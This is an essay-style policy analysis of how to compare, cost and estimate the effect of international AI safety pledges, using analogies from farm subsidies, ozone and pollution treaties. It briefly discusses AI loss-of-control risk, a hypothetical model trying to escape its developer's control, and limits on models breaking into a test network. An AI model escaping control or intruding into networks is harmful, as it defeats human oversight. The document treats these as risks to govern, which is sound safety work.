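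Process commitments are comparable only if the tests are equally thorough and cover the same range of models. If A's institute tests six of its ten frontier models for 400 hours each, and B's tests its only model for 50 hours, B's perfect rate is the less impressive result. It also matters which models A left out, since the six it tested might serve only a tenth of users. A can also improve its rate by changing what counts as a frontier model. If it drops three of the untested models from the list, it has tested six out of seven, or 86 per cent.

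Comparing outcome figures across states requires running the same test with the same tools and effort, and estimating what would have happened without each pledge. Suppose states A, B and C all promise that their developers will not build a model that can break into a stated test network. A's developers abandon two such models because of the pledge, B's developer had no plans to build one, and C has no frontier developer. All three states keep the pledge, but only A's pledge changed what developers did.

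The pledge would require more of State C if it also covered foreign models available there, because C would then have to block some of them. Comparing two capability limits therefore starts with checking whether they cover the same models.

An estimate of what would have happened without a pledge is easy to manipulate. A government that expects credit for abandoned models has a reason to announce plans for models that nobody intended to build. An outside body should make the estimate before the pledge takes effect.

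### How the OECD adds up farm support

Government support for farmers varies as much as AI safety pledges do. One government pays farmers by the hectare, another lends to them cheaply, and a third puts a tariff on foreign wheat and pays them nothing. In 1982, OECD ministers asked for a way to measure how much each country protected its farmers. The OECD adapted a method that the economist Tim Josling had used in the 1970s. It now publishes estimates every year, and its *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) covers 56 countries.

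The common unit is the money that a country's policies transfer to farmers in a year. In its manual, the OECD (2010) includes both payments from the budget and revenue that the government gives up, for example through tax concessions. For a tariff, analysts multiply the quantity produced by the difference between the price farmers receive and the price at the border.

Suppose a tariff keeps wheat at 250 a tonne when it costs 200 at the border. If farmers grow 10 million tonnes, buyers pay them an extra 500 million because of the tariff. Direct payments of 100 million bring total support to 600 million. The farmers take in 2.6 billion, so support is 23 per cent of their receipts. The OECD uses this percentage to compare countries, because the cash total depends heavily on the size of a country's farm sector.

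The choice of measure can change the ranking, as it did with the three invented states. According to Seed World's *OECD Urges Countries to Shift Agricultural Subsidies Toward Innovation* (2024), the United States provided 15 per cent of the farm support in 54 countries in 2021–23, second only to China. But *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* (2025) reports that, as a share of farm receipts, American support in 2022–24 was slightly below Canada's 8.2 per cent and well below the OECD average of 13.2 per cent. The two figures cover different years, and the first also includes support for consumers and for farming in general.

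The result depends heavily on assumptions, above all about the border price. Analysts have to adjust it for transport, processing and quality to make the prices comparable. If they judged the foreign wheat to be of lower quality and 230 to be a fair comparison price, the value of the tariff would fall from 500 million to 200 million. Dairy Farmers of Canada, which has an obvious interest in a lower estimate, objects to using New Zealand's milk price as the reference. It argues that this price does not reflect the conditions of year-round supply, because some New Zealand farmers get almost twice as much for milk in winter.

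The OECD counts a policy as support for farmers only if farmers are the sole or main beneficiaries, so it leaves out a tax break for all small businesses even if farmers gain a lot from it. Anyone adding up AI safety spending would similarly have to decide whether to include spending on cybersecurity.

### What the single number loses

The OECD first defined its measure as the payment that would compensate farmers for the income they would lose if a policy ended, but the figures did not measure that. In 1990 it redefined the measure as the sum of the transfers to farmers, and in 1999 it renamed it from "producer subsidy equivalent" to "producer support estimate". The OECD's manual now describes it as a measure of governments' "level of effort" and warns against reading it as a measure of effects. Effort and effects can differ greatly. When governments subsidise inputs such as fertiliser,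 only 25 per cent of the money becomes extra income for farmers, according to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025).

The estimate can also change when policy does not. If the world price of wheat fell from 200 to 150 while the domestic price stayed at 250, the value of the tariff would double to 1 billion. Conversely, a large reform can look modest. Switzerland abolished all state guarantees for farm prices and sales and redesigned most of its direct payments, but its support fell only from 77 to 60 per cent of farm receipts between 1986–88 and 2005–07.

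Some policies cancel each other out in the total. In 2022–24, 54 countries gave individual producers 624 billion dollars a year, while some of the same countries, mainly India and Argentina, took 179 billion a year from farmers by holding prices down. The net figure of 445 billion is correct but doesn't show either policy. If a country gave sugar farmers as much through higher prices as it took from rice farmers through lower ones, its net figure would be zero, the same as if it had done neither.

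Despite these weaknesses, the measure gives governments and lobbies a common set of figures to argue about. In November 2026, FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* reported a gap of 4.4 percentage points between Britain and the EU. The OECD acknowledges in *Is the Concept of the Producer Support Estimate in Need of Revision?* that people often focus too narrowly on a few aggregate numbers.

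When governments agreed on binding limits to farm support at the World Trade Organization (WTO), they used a different calculation. It compares a country's official support price with a fixed reference price, generally the average for 1986–88, instead of the current world price. A fall in the world price therefore cannot put a government in breach, but the result no longer measures how much support farmers receive. The calculation also counts price support only where the government sets an official price, so a government could remove that support from the count by abolishing the official price, even if it kept the tariff.

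Drafters of AI pledges could likewise use one measure to judge whether a state kept its word and another to judge whether it did its share. The first must change only when the state does something, while the second must reflect current conditions, including how fast other states' AI industries are growing.

### Could one number work for AI?

An AI version of the OECD's estimate would add up the cost of everything a state does for safety or makes others do. It would include the state's safety budget, the tests developers must pay for, and the sales they lose when a rule delays or forbids a release. Those lost sales, like the value of a tariff, don't appear in any budget.

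Suppose B delays its one model for 30 days of testing, and the developer would have earned 10 million a day. The delay adds 300 million to B's budget of 80 million, for a total of 380 million. If A tests models only after release and pays for the tests from its safety budget, its total stays at 100 million. But if B's developer would have spent 20 of those days on its own checks anyway, the rule added only 10 days, which cost 100 million, and B's total is 180 million. Analysts can look up the border price of wheat, but they cannot observe when a developer would have released a model without the rule.

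A measure based on cost also gives slower work a higher score. If B's institute took 60 days to do the same tests, B's total could rise to 680 million without making anyone safer. The estimate for farm support has a similar flaw because it counts wasteful transfers in full, but nobody claims that more farm support is always better. A state would want a high AI safety score, however, and could get one by being inefficient.

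Analysts can probably estimate the states' spending on one scale, and perhaps the cost of required tests. A total that also includes the cost of delayed or forbidden models will probably depend more on the analyst's assumptions than on what the states did.

Economists who compare climate policies have reached a similar conclusion. Aldy and Pizer (2016) argue that no single comprehensive and measurable indicator works for every country, and suggest using a set of indicators, as people do to judge the health of an economy. The set in *The Road to Paris and Beyond*, published in Resources, covers emissions levels, emissions cuts, effects on carbon and energy prices, and costs. The IMF's *A framework for comparing climate mitigation policies across countries* (2022) is more ambitious and tries to compare carbon prices, fuel taxes, subsidy reforms and regulations, which at least share a target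 that can be measured in tonnes of emissions.

Even with a set of indicators, someone has to recalculate the states' own figures. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Common Metrics* (2011) applied the same international data sources to almost every country and compared their climate pledges on four measures. Its results could differ from the governments' numbers, and the comparison left out population, income per person and the cost of cutting emissions. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that professionals assess countries' efforts regularly and independently.

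For AI, such a body could publish five figures for each state every year: cash spending under a common definition, technical staff, the number of untested frontier models, the average hours of specialist testing per model, and the results of one common test. Readers could then see that State A spends the most and left four models untested, and that State C has no frontier models to test.

Existing indexes cover more than AI safety pledges. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) assesses how countries govern AI in general, including rights and social effects. It finds that the same principles can become enforceable duties in one country and remain largely aspirational in another. An index that recorded only whether governments had adopted these principles would give both countries the same score.

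### Dividing the cost

To decide whether each state did its share, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the total. Suppose the three states agree that the 200 million a year they already spend in total is enough.

| How to divide 200 million | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Equal amounts | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| By GDP | 175 | 21 | 4 |
| By AI research | 192 | 8 | 0.2 |
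| By number of frontier models | 182 | 18 | 0 |

Dividing the total by GDP reflects ability to pay, while dividing it by research or by models reflects responsibility for the danger. People can reasonably disagree about which is fairer, but under all three rules A pays 75 to 92 million too little, and B and C pay more than their share. Only an equal split would excuse A. Paying more than their share does not show that B and C are doing enough, because the 200 million total may be far too little.

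States can also abuse each rule. For example, a state could lower its share by counting ten versions of a model as one, so the computing power used in training would be a better basis than the number of models.

Governments will also plead special circumstances. A climate negotiating text quoted in C2ES's *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts* (2009) asked for comparable efforts among developed countries, "taking into account differences in their national circumstances". C2ES lists climate, geography, resources, economic structure and trade among the relevant factors, which are harder to quantify than population or GDP. With so many factors, almost any government can find one to justify doing less.

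### The same pledge for every state?

A uniform pledge is easier to negotiate and check, because nobody has to agree on which category a state belongs to. It also prevents developers from avoiding requirements by moving their work to another state. If C were exempt from testing because it is small, a developer in A could train its next model in C, and the model would be just as dangerous. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* accepts that countries with different risks and capacities may have good reasons to govern AI differently, but warns that fragmentation becomes a problem when it prevents a shared minimum of protection.

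How fair a uniform pledge is depends on its form. If each of the three states had to spend 50 million on safety, C would have to spend the equivalent of half its total AI research budget, while A could halve its safety budget and still comply. If each state instead pledged the same share of GDP, as in NATO's defence target, larger economies would pay more. A uniform duty to test every frontier model before release would also vary with each state's circumstances, since A would have to run ten tests, B one and C none.

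The argument for different pledges is that states differ in capacity and responsibility. C might not find enough specialists to run a good institute, and A's developers create most of the danger. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes dividing responsibilities according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and foundations for governance. Leading developers would assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have the right to supervise them. For C, that right could mean receiving A's full test results.

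States without frontier developers can also make pledges. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines places that cannot regulate a model's development but can influence how people use it and what its developer has to prove. C could promise that its public services will buy only models that a competent institute has tested. The study also cites Leicht, who argues that such countries' attempts to constrain frontier development were always marginal and are now counterproductive. A small market may indeed lose access to a model before it changes how developers build them. C would have more influence if it made the promise together with other buyers.

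Fixed categories become outdated, and countries have reasons to stay in the lenient one. The WTO rules exempt farm support worth up to 5 per cent of the value of production in developed countries and 10 per cent in developing ones, so a country close to the boundary would prefer to count as developing. In AI, the study of middle powers already treats France and Canada as boundary cases, because companies there train general-purpose models but fall below the study's threshold for computing power.

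A drafter can avoid categories by using a formula for the money and a trigger for the testing:

> Each signatory will pay a share of the joint testing fund equal to the average of two figures: its share of the signatories' combined GDP, and its share of the computing power that developers in the signatories' countries used to train frontier models in the previous year. The fund will recalculate both figures every January. Before a developer in any signatory's country releases a frontier model, that signatory will have the model tested under the protocol in Annex A.

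If all eleven models took the same amount of computing power, A would pay about 179 million of a 200 million fund, B 20 million and C 2 million. If a company in C trained a frontier model, C would have to have it tested before release, and C's payment would rise the following January, without new negotiations. A would probably demand influence in proportion to its payment. The others could give A more say over the budget, but not over the results of tests on its own developers' models.

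## Estimating how much a pledge reduces risk

A state can contribute its full share and keep every clause of its pledge without reducing risk. A state complies if it does what it promised, but its pledge is effective if risk is lower than it would have been without the pledge. State A, one of the three invented states, promised to test half its frontier models and tested 60 per cent. If it was already testing 60 per cent before it signed, it complied fully but the pledge had no effect.

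### Why high compliance proves little

Researchers who study treaties have found that states mostly comply, even when nobody punishes those that don't. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes saw this as a reason for optimism. In their view, which critics call the managerial school, states seldom break a treaty to gain an advantage. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or social and economic conditions have changed. Their proposed remedies are money and expertise, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about what each state is doing. They argue that sanctions are expensive, work mainly against weak countries and can provoke retaliation. A small state that promised to test AI models but could not hire any testers would fit this account.

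Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept the finding but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

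A treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because the gain from cheating grows faster with depth than the gain from cooperating. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country can punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

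Some historical evidence fits this model. SALT II, the missile treaty of 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides had planned. Trade rules did become much stricter, and governments also strengthened the penalties for breaking them. Under the old system a country could veto retaliation against itself, but since 1995 the WTO has authorised retaliation unless every member objects.

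The START treaty of 1991 is a harder case, because it cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaty. This is a fair point, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because someone could say of almost any deep treaty without penalties that the states had come to want the change anyway.

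### What would have happened without the pledge

Any estimate of a pledge's effect needs a counterfactual, an account of what the state would have done without the pledge. Downs and colleagues suggest two crude ones, that things would have stayed as they were when the states signed or that the earlier trend would have continued. A third could come from similar states that did not sign.

Suppose a state released 14 untested models two years before its pledge, 12 the year before and 10 in the year it signed. Two years later it released 5. Over the same two years, similar states that made no pledge went from 10 to 7.

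| Assumption about a world without the pledge | Untested models expected | Reduction credited to the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes after signing | 10 | 5 |
| The earlier trend continues | 6 | 1 |
| The state changes as much as similar states | 7 | 2 |

A government will probably prefer the first row. The third is usually the most convincing, but it can give a misleading estimate if the states that signed were already more worried about AI than the others. It can also understate the pledge's effect, because a developer that tests a model for one country may release the tested version everywhere.

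As with spending pledges, the choice of baseline year can make a government's record look better than it is. A voluntary programme for American metal finishers, launched in 1998, measured progress from 1992. More than 300 firms joined and could show reductions, but many of those reductions came before the programme existed, according to a study described by Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

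Bernauer, in *The effect of international environmental institutions*, separates how close states came to a goal from how much of that progress an institution caused. If the goal in the example is zero untested models, the state has gone halfway, from 10 untested models to 5. By the third estimate, the pledge caused two-fifths of that progress. Bernauer also reports the realists' objection that power and national interests can produce both the treaty and the result. For example, a government frightened by an AI incident might sign a pledge and tighten its testing in the same month, but it might have tightened testing anyway.

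A treaty's results also depend on how difficult its problem is. Only a few factories make the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but millions of people could trade in endangered species. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, 2006) uses this contrast to show why a treaty may look well designed when its problem was merely easier. The easier problem may also have allowed states to agree on stronger monitoring, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the design and the problem. Mitchell therefore recommends comparing treaties that deal with similar problems.

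### Multiplying the links

A drafter who has to choose a pledge before any results exist can roughly estimate how much it would reduce risk by breaking its effect into steps. The numbers below are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Link | Testing pledge | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt the pledge | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| They carry it out | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The test catches the hazard, or the limit covers it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
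| Someone acts on the finding | 0.6 | not needed |
| Share of world risk within these states' reach | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected reduction in world risk | 6.5% | 4.9% |

Each number in the last row is the product of the numbers above it. For the testing pledge this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.065, and for the capability limit it is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.049.

The limit has a much stronger risk link than the testing pledge. If states adopted and fully kept both pledges, the limit would reduce world risk by 27 per cent and the testing pledge by 9 per cent. The limit has the lower estimate in the table mainly because few states are likely to accept it. If its chance of adoption rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the two estimates would be equal.

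A government already committed to adopting whichever pledge it chooses can leave out the first link. The estimated reduction in risk is then 7.2 per cent for the testing pledge and 16.2 per cent for the limit. A group of states that has already agreed to act should therefore prefer the limit, but a diplomat who still has to persuade reluctant states could reasonably prefer the testing pledge.

Doubling any link doubles the result, but no link can rise above 1, so the lowest one has the most room for improvement. For the testing pledge, the lowest link is the share of world risk within reach. Covering all world risk would raise the reduction to 21.6 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for perfect tests and 7.2 per cent for perfect adoption. For the capability limit, perfecting either adoption or reach would give a reduction of 16.2 per cent. The choice of which link to improve also depends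 on cost, because better tests may be far cheaper than persuading another government.

The links can also affect one another. If diplomats raised adoption of the limit from 0.3 to 0.6 by pressing reluctant governments, but the chance that governments kept to it fell from 0.6 to 0.3 as a result, they would have gained nothing. Reach also depends on which states sign, so a pledge that attracts only states without frontier developers covers much less than 30 per cent of the risk, however many sign.

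So far the calculation assumes that nothing would have happened without a pledge. Suppose developers would have run and acted on equally good tests in half of all cases anyway. Only the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is then due to the testing pledge, which reduces risk by 2.4 per cent. If models would have stayed within the capability limit in one case in five anyway, the limit reduces risk by 3.2 per cent, more than the testing pledge does.

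### When the risk moves elsewhere

Displacement reduces these figures further. If a fraction *d* of the prevented risk reappears where the pledge does not apply, each figure must be multiplied by 1 − *d*. Developers have little reason to move abroad to escape a month of testing, so *d* might be 0.1 for the testing pledge, which leaves 5.8 per cent. They have a much stronger reason to escape a ban on their best product. If *d* is 0.5 for the capability limit, its figure falls to 2.4 per cent.

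The value of *d* can be greater than 1. If developers moved to a country where thieves could easily steal their models, the risk there might grow by more than it fell at home. If *d* were 1.2, the capability limit would increase world risk by about 1 per cent.

Good effects can spread in the same way. If a developer fixes a dangerous model for the states that test it and then sells the fixed version everywhere, the pledge reaches a larger share of the world's risk than those states account for. Increasing reach from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the testing pledge's estimated risk reduction from 6.5 to 10.8 per cent.

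### Plans and inspections

Pollution control offers some of the best evidence on how much a procedure reduces harm. In the early 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Campaigners later seemed likely to win a ban or phase-out of many toxic chemicals, so industry negotiated a law that required only planning instead. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, firms had to analyse how they used toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less and report on their planning to the state, but they did not have to follow the plan. The legislature passed the law unanimously in 1989, which suggests that the gap in adoption between the two invented pledges is realistic.

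Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) uses data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants that had to plan with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws had larger decreases in toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. At the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise, Bennear put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) compared with similar plants. The duty to write a plan may have had this effect because managers had never looked for changes that would also save money, and once they found some, they had good reason to make them.

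Percentages are more useful for the chain. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent. It also provides some evidence on inputs: each $100,000 of federal matching funds was associated with a fall of 1 to 1.5 per cent. But the money may not have caused the fall, because states that were already trying harder may have obtained more of it. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that plants reduced air emissions by an average of 15 per cent after an inspection under the Clean Air Act.

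The 15 per cent effect measured for inspections corresponds to two links in the testing pledge combined, catching the hazard and acting on the finding. The invented figures for these links, 0.5 and 0.6, multiply to 0.3, twice the measured effect. Using 0.15 instead would lower the testing pledge's estimated risk reduction to 3.2 per cent. Factory emissions are only a loose guide to dangerous AI models, but the comparison is a reason to suspect that the invented figures are optimistic.

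The data on toxic releases also come from the plants themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from changes in reporting.

Planning may do less to prevent accidents, which are closer to the AI harms that worry governments most. Coglianese and Nash cite a study of British sites with environmental management systems, which are internal procedures for setting goals, training staff and checking progress. These sites kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study might have missed a modest benefit.

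### Health scores and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether measures of capacity predict results. The Global Health Security Index, first published in 2019, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. The World Health Organization (WHO) also ran joint external evaluations, in which national and foreign experts scored a country's capacities from 1 to 5.

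The first studies were discouraging. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that neither score correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to report more harm from COVID-19, the opposite of what the index should predict.

Defenders of the scores objected that countries with good laboratories count more of their COVID-19 deaths. Governments reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years). High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus was far more likely to kill old people.

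Correcting for missed deaths and for age can reverse a ranking. Suppose a well-prepared country reports 100 deaths per 100,000 people and misses none, while a poorly prepared one reports 20 but misses three deaths out of four. The true figures are 100 and 80. If the first country's older population doubles its expected death rate, its age-adjusted figure is 50, which is better than the second country's 80.

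Studies using corrected data still disagree. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (*The Lancet*, 2022) studied 177 countries, adjusted for factors including age, and found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with lower infection rates. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found fewer in countries with higher scores on the index. The two studies measured different outcomes, and neither can show that preparedness caused the difference.

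Laboratories and trained staff can still be useful. The scores mostly measured what a country had ready before the pandemic, and leaders could ignore their experts or lose the public's cooperation. An AI safety institute with excellent staff would have the same weakness if ministers did not act on its findings. A pledge of money or staff should therefore count for little in the chain until there is evidence for the later links.

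### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. It resembles a compute cap more than a risk-level pledge, because it restricts the cause of the harm instead of promising a certain amount of ozone. The first version required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required developed countries to phase them out by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have cut their use of the controlled chemicals by about 98 per cent since 1990. The links for adoption, compliance and reach are all close to 1.

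How much credit the treaty deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues classed it as shallow because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. They cited two economic studies from 1994, one of which concluded that the treaty codified reductions that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. By contrast, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of these chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065.

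The treaty probably did much more than its early critics thought and less than the simulation suggests. Decades of unrestricted growth in CFCs were improbable, since the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But voluntary cuts by Western companies would not have stopped new producers in other countries, and the critics judged the treaty shallow before most of the phase-out in developing countries had happened.

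Affordable substitutes made the phase-out much easier. Mitchell notes that states may ban a harmful activity when alternatives exist at a reasonable cost, and otherwise only restrain its growth. A limit on an AI capability would be more likely to work where developers can sell a nearly equivalent product without it, such as a research assistant for biologists that cannot help with weapons. It would be much harder to apply to a capability that customers want for legitimate work, such as finding flaws in software.

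Restricting CFCs also displaced some of the harm onto their substitutes. HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too. Drafters of AI pledges should expect similar displacement. A cap on training, for instance, could push developers towards models that use more computing power when they answer questions.

States could also check the result with atmospheric measurements instead of relying on official reports, but nobody has a comparable instrument for AI risk. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

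### Work that nobody counts

Measuring one task can also make people neglect others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this in 1991 with an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If effort on one task leaves less for the rest, a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. A teacher paid according to test scores may drill pupils for the test and spend less time encouraging their curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus, because employees usually do some unmeasured work willingly.

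An AI safety institute could face the same problem. Suppose its specialists have 100 weeks of working time. They spend 50 on a standard test for biological weapons knowledge and 50 looking for dangers that nobody has listed. The government then pledges to increase the number of standard tests, so the institute spends 90 weeks on testing and 10 on the search. The number of reported tests rises by 80 per cent. If each activity has diminishing returns, so that its value is 10 times the square root of the weeks spent on it, the total value falls from 141 to 126.

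This could make the pledge look better kept while making the tests less likely to catch the hazard. If the chance of carrying out the testing rose from 0.8 to 0.95, but the chance of catching the hazard fell from 0.5 to 0.35, the testing pledge would reduce risk by 5.4 per cent instead of 6.5. A drafter can prevent this by reserving part of the specialists' time for open-ended work.

### Links without direct AI evidence

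Most of the evidence above comes from factories, viruses and refrigerators. For AI itself, the record is very uneven.

| Link | What is known about AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | many governments sign declarations and weak process pledges | a state that has adopted a risk-level pledge or capability limit |
| Carrying out | companies met 53 per cent of the indicators for their White House commitments, judging by public documents | a similar record for states |
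| Catching the hazard | tests do find dangerous abilities | the number of dangers they miss |
| Acting on the finding | individual cases in which a developer or government responded | the share of serious findings that lead to a change |
| Share of world risk | where many of the chips and developers are | how much risk each of them creates |
| Displacement | reasons to expect it | a strict state pledge whose effects anyone could observe |

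No state has yet tried a capability limit, so the figures for displacement and for the chance that a state would keep the pledge are still guesses. The share of world risk may never be measurable, because it depends on harms that have not happened.

The catch rate is probably the easiest missing number to estimate, because auditors can plant dangers in models. If the testers found 10 of 20 planted dangers, the best estimate would be 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.27 to 0.73. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the testing pledge would reduce risk by between 3.5 and 9.5 per cent. Planted dangers may be easier to find than real ones, so the true figure could well be lower.

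## Choosing a form and combining forms

Planting dangers in models can eventually show how well a testing pledge works, but drafters have to choose a form of pledge before anyone has tried this. They can narrow the choice by answering five questions in order.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can others observe the result? | an outcome pledge, usually a capability limit | ask the next question |
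| Do experts know how the means lead to the result? | a narrow process pledge, such as a stated test or safeguard | a broad duty to manage risks, with audits |
| Does the state host frontier developers? | promises about how developers build and test models | promises about the models people there buy and use, or money for joint testing |
| Can the state carry out what it promises? | keep the form chosen so far | an input pledge now, and a date for the rest |
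| Will the measure go stale before the signatories can revise it? | a rule that tightens automatically, or an early review | a fixed rule or number |

A drafter should first consider promising a result, because the state then remains free to find the cheapest way to achieve it. The drafter should give up that freedom only if outsiders could not tell whether the state had achieved the result. Outsiders can check a promised result on hacking, because another state's institute can repeat the tests, but they often cannot check one on the theft of a trained model, because even the government may never learn that thieves have copied it. Security engineers do know most of the ways thieves could get in, so the state can instead promise that inspectors will check for stated protections, such as strict limits on who can copy the files.

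A broad duty to manage risks suits loss of control, because nobody can observe how likely a model is to escape its developer's control and experts disagree about what would prevent it. But Coglianese and Lazer point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that regulators then have to step in at several stages of production and that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. If researchers find a reliable test of whether a model would try to escape, a state could replace the duty with a limit.

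A state with no frontier developers can keep a promise to test every domestic model without testing anything, so it should make a promise about foreign models. A state that cannot yet hire testers should promise to fund and create testing posts now, and to begin testing on a stated date.

A measure that becomes outdated quickly is a problem only if revising it takes longer. A fixed compute cap can be far too loose by the time states agree on a new one, while an inflation-adjusted sum of money stays suitable for much longer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving details that change often to whichever body can update them most easily. In a pledge between states, this usually means putting them in an annex that a technical panel can amend without another summit.

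### A limit, a procedure and a budget

For many dangers, one form of commitment is not enough. A capability limit sets out what the government wants to achieve, but nobody will know whether the limit holds unless someone tests the models. Testing needs people and computers, and a later government could cut both. A combined pledge therefore sets a limit as the aim, requires a testing procedure to check it, and commits a minimum of money and staff (a resource floor) to support the testing.

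*Organizational Control*, a management study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, offers some support for this. It found that supervising behaviour and measuring output do not substitute for each other. Managers can direct behaviour when they know which actions lead to the result, and they measure output when they need legitimate evidence of performance. A government that has to instruct its own officials and convince other states needs both.

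State B, the middle-sized of the three invented states, spends 80 million a year on AI safety and has one frontier developer. It could pledge the following:

> 1. From 1 January 2029, no AI model developed or offered to customers in the country will be able to break into the test network in Annex A without human help.
> 2. From the same date, the national AI safety institute will test every frontier model from a domestic developer twice, before the developer first runs it as an agent and again before release. Before a foreign frontier model goes on sale, the institute will obtain and check a full test report from another signatory's institute.
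> 3. If a model enters the network during a test, the regulator will within three days forbid anyone to run or sell it in the country, except in tests that the institute supervises.
> 4. In each financial year from 2028–29, the government will pay the institute at least 30 million in cash, at 2027–28 prices. The institute will employ at least 60 full-time equivalent technical staff, averaged over the year. At least 25 of them will look for dangers that Annex A does not cover.
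> 5. By 30 September each year, the national audit office will publish a separate finding on each of clauses 1 to 4, starting with clause 1. It will not give an overall score.

| Clause | Form | Proof | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | capability limit | results of 20 attempts by each model, with a sample repeated by another signatory's institute | every January and July, when the institute replaces the network |
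| 2 | process, narrow | dated test reports, matched against a list of all frontier models in development or on sale | January 2030 |
| 3 | process, narrow | the dated order, and a later check that nobody is running or selling the model | January 2030 |
| 4 | input | audited accounts and staff records | January 2031 |
| 5 | process, narrow | the published findings | January 2033 |

The numbers are invented, but a drafter can estimate a realistic floor from the work the procedure requires. Suppose the developer produces up to four new models a year and the institute tests each one twice. If each test takes 5,000 hours of specialists' time, the eight tests take 40,000 hours. A full-time specialist works about 1,600 hours a year, so the institute needs 25 people for the tests. Another 25 search for unlisted dangers and ten check foreign reports. At 200,000 each, the 60 specialists cost 12 million,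 and computing time and test networks might cost another 18 million. Each further model would require about six more specialists, so State B should bring the review forward if its developer starts producing models faster.

The floor is far below State B's present budget, so it protects the tests from future cuts but adds no new money.

If a dangerous model reaches the market, the records should show whether the institute missed the danger, never tested the model or lacked the staff to do so. However, Clause 1 puts State B in breach as soon as its own institute finds a model that can enter the network, so ministers may prefer undemanding tests. The main protection against this is the right of other institutes to repeat the tests.

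### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international agreements and outlines a new one, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under this treaty, training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would trigger a series of checks, not a ban.

AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. This duty would also suit a state that hosts data centres but no frontier developers.

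Combining a compute threshold with an audit offsets the weaknesses of each. Computing power is easy to detect and count but is only a rough guide to danger. An audit assesses the danger directly but costs too much to carry out on every model. The threshold therefore determines which models are audited, and the results determine what happens to them. Setting the threshold too low does less damage than setting a compute cap too low, because a harmless model can still go ahead after its audit.

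For the states, this is a process pledge. A state would break it by failing to audit a model or stop its development, but not merely because a dangerous model existed.

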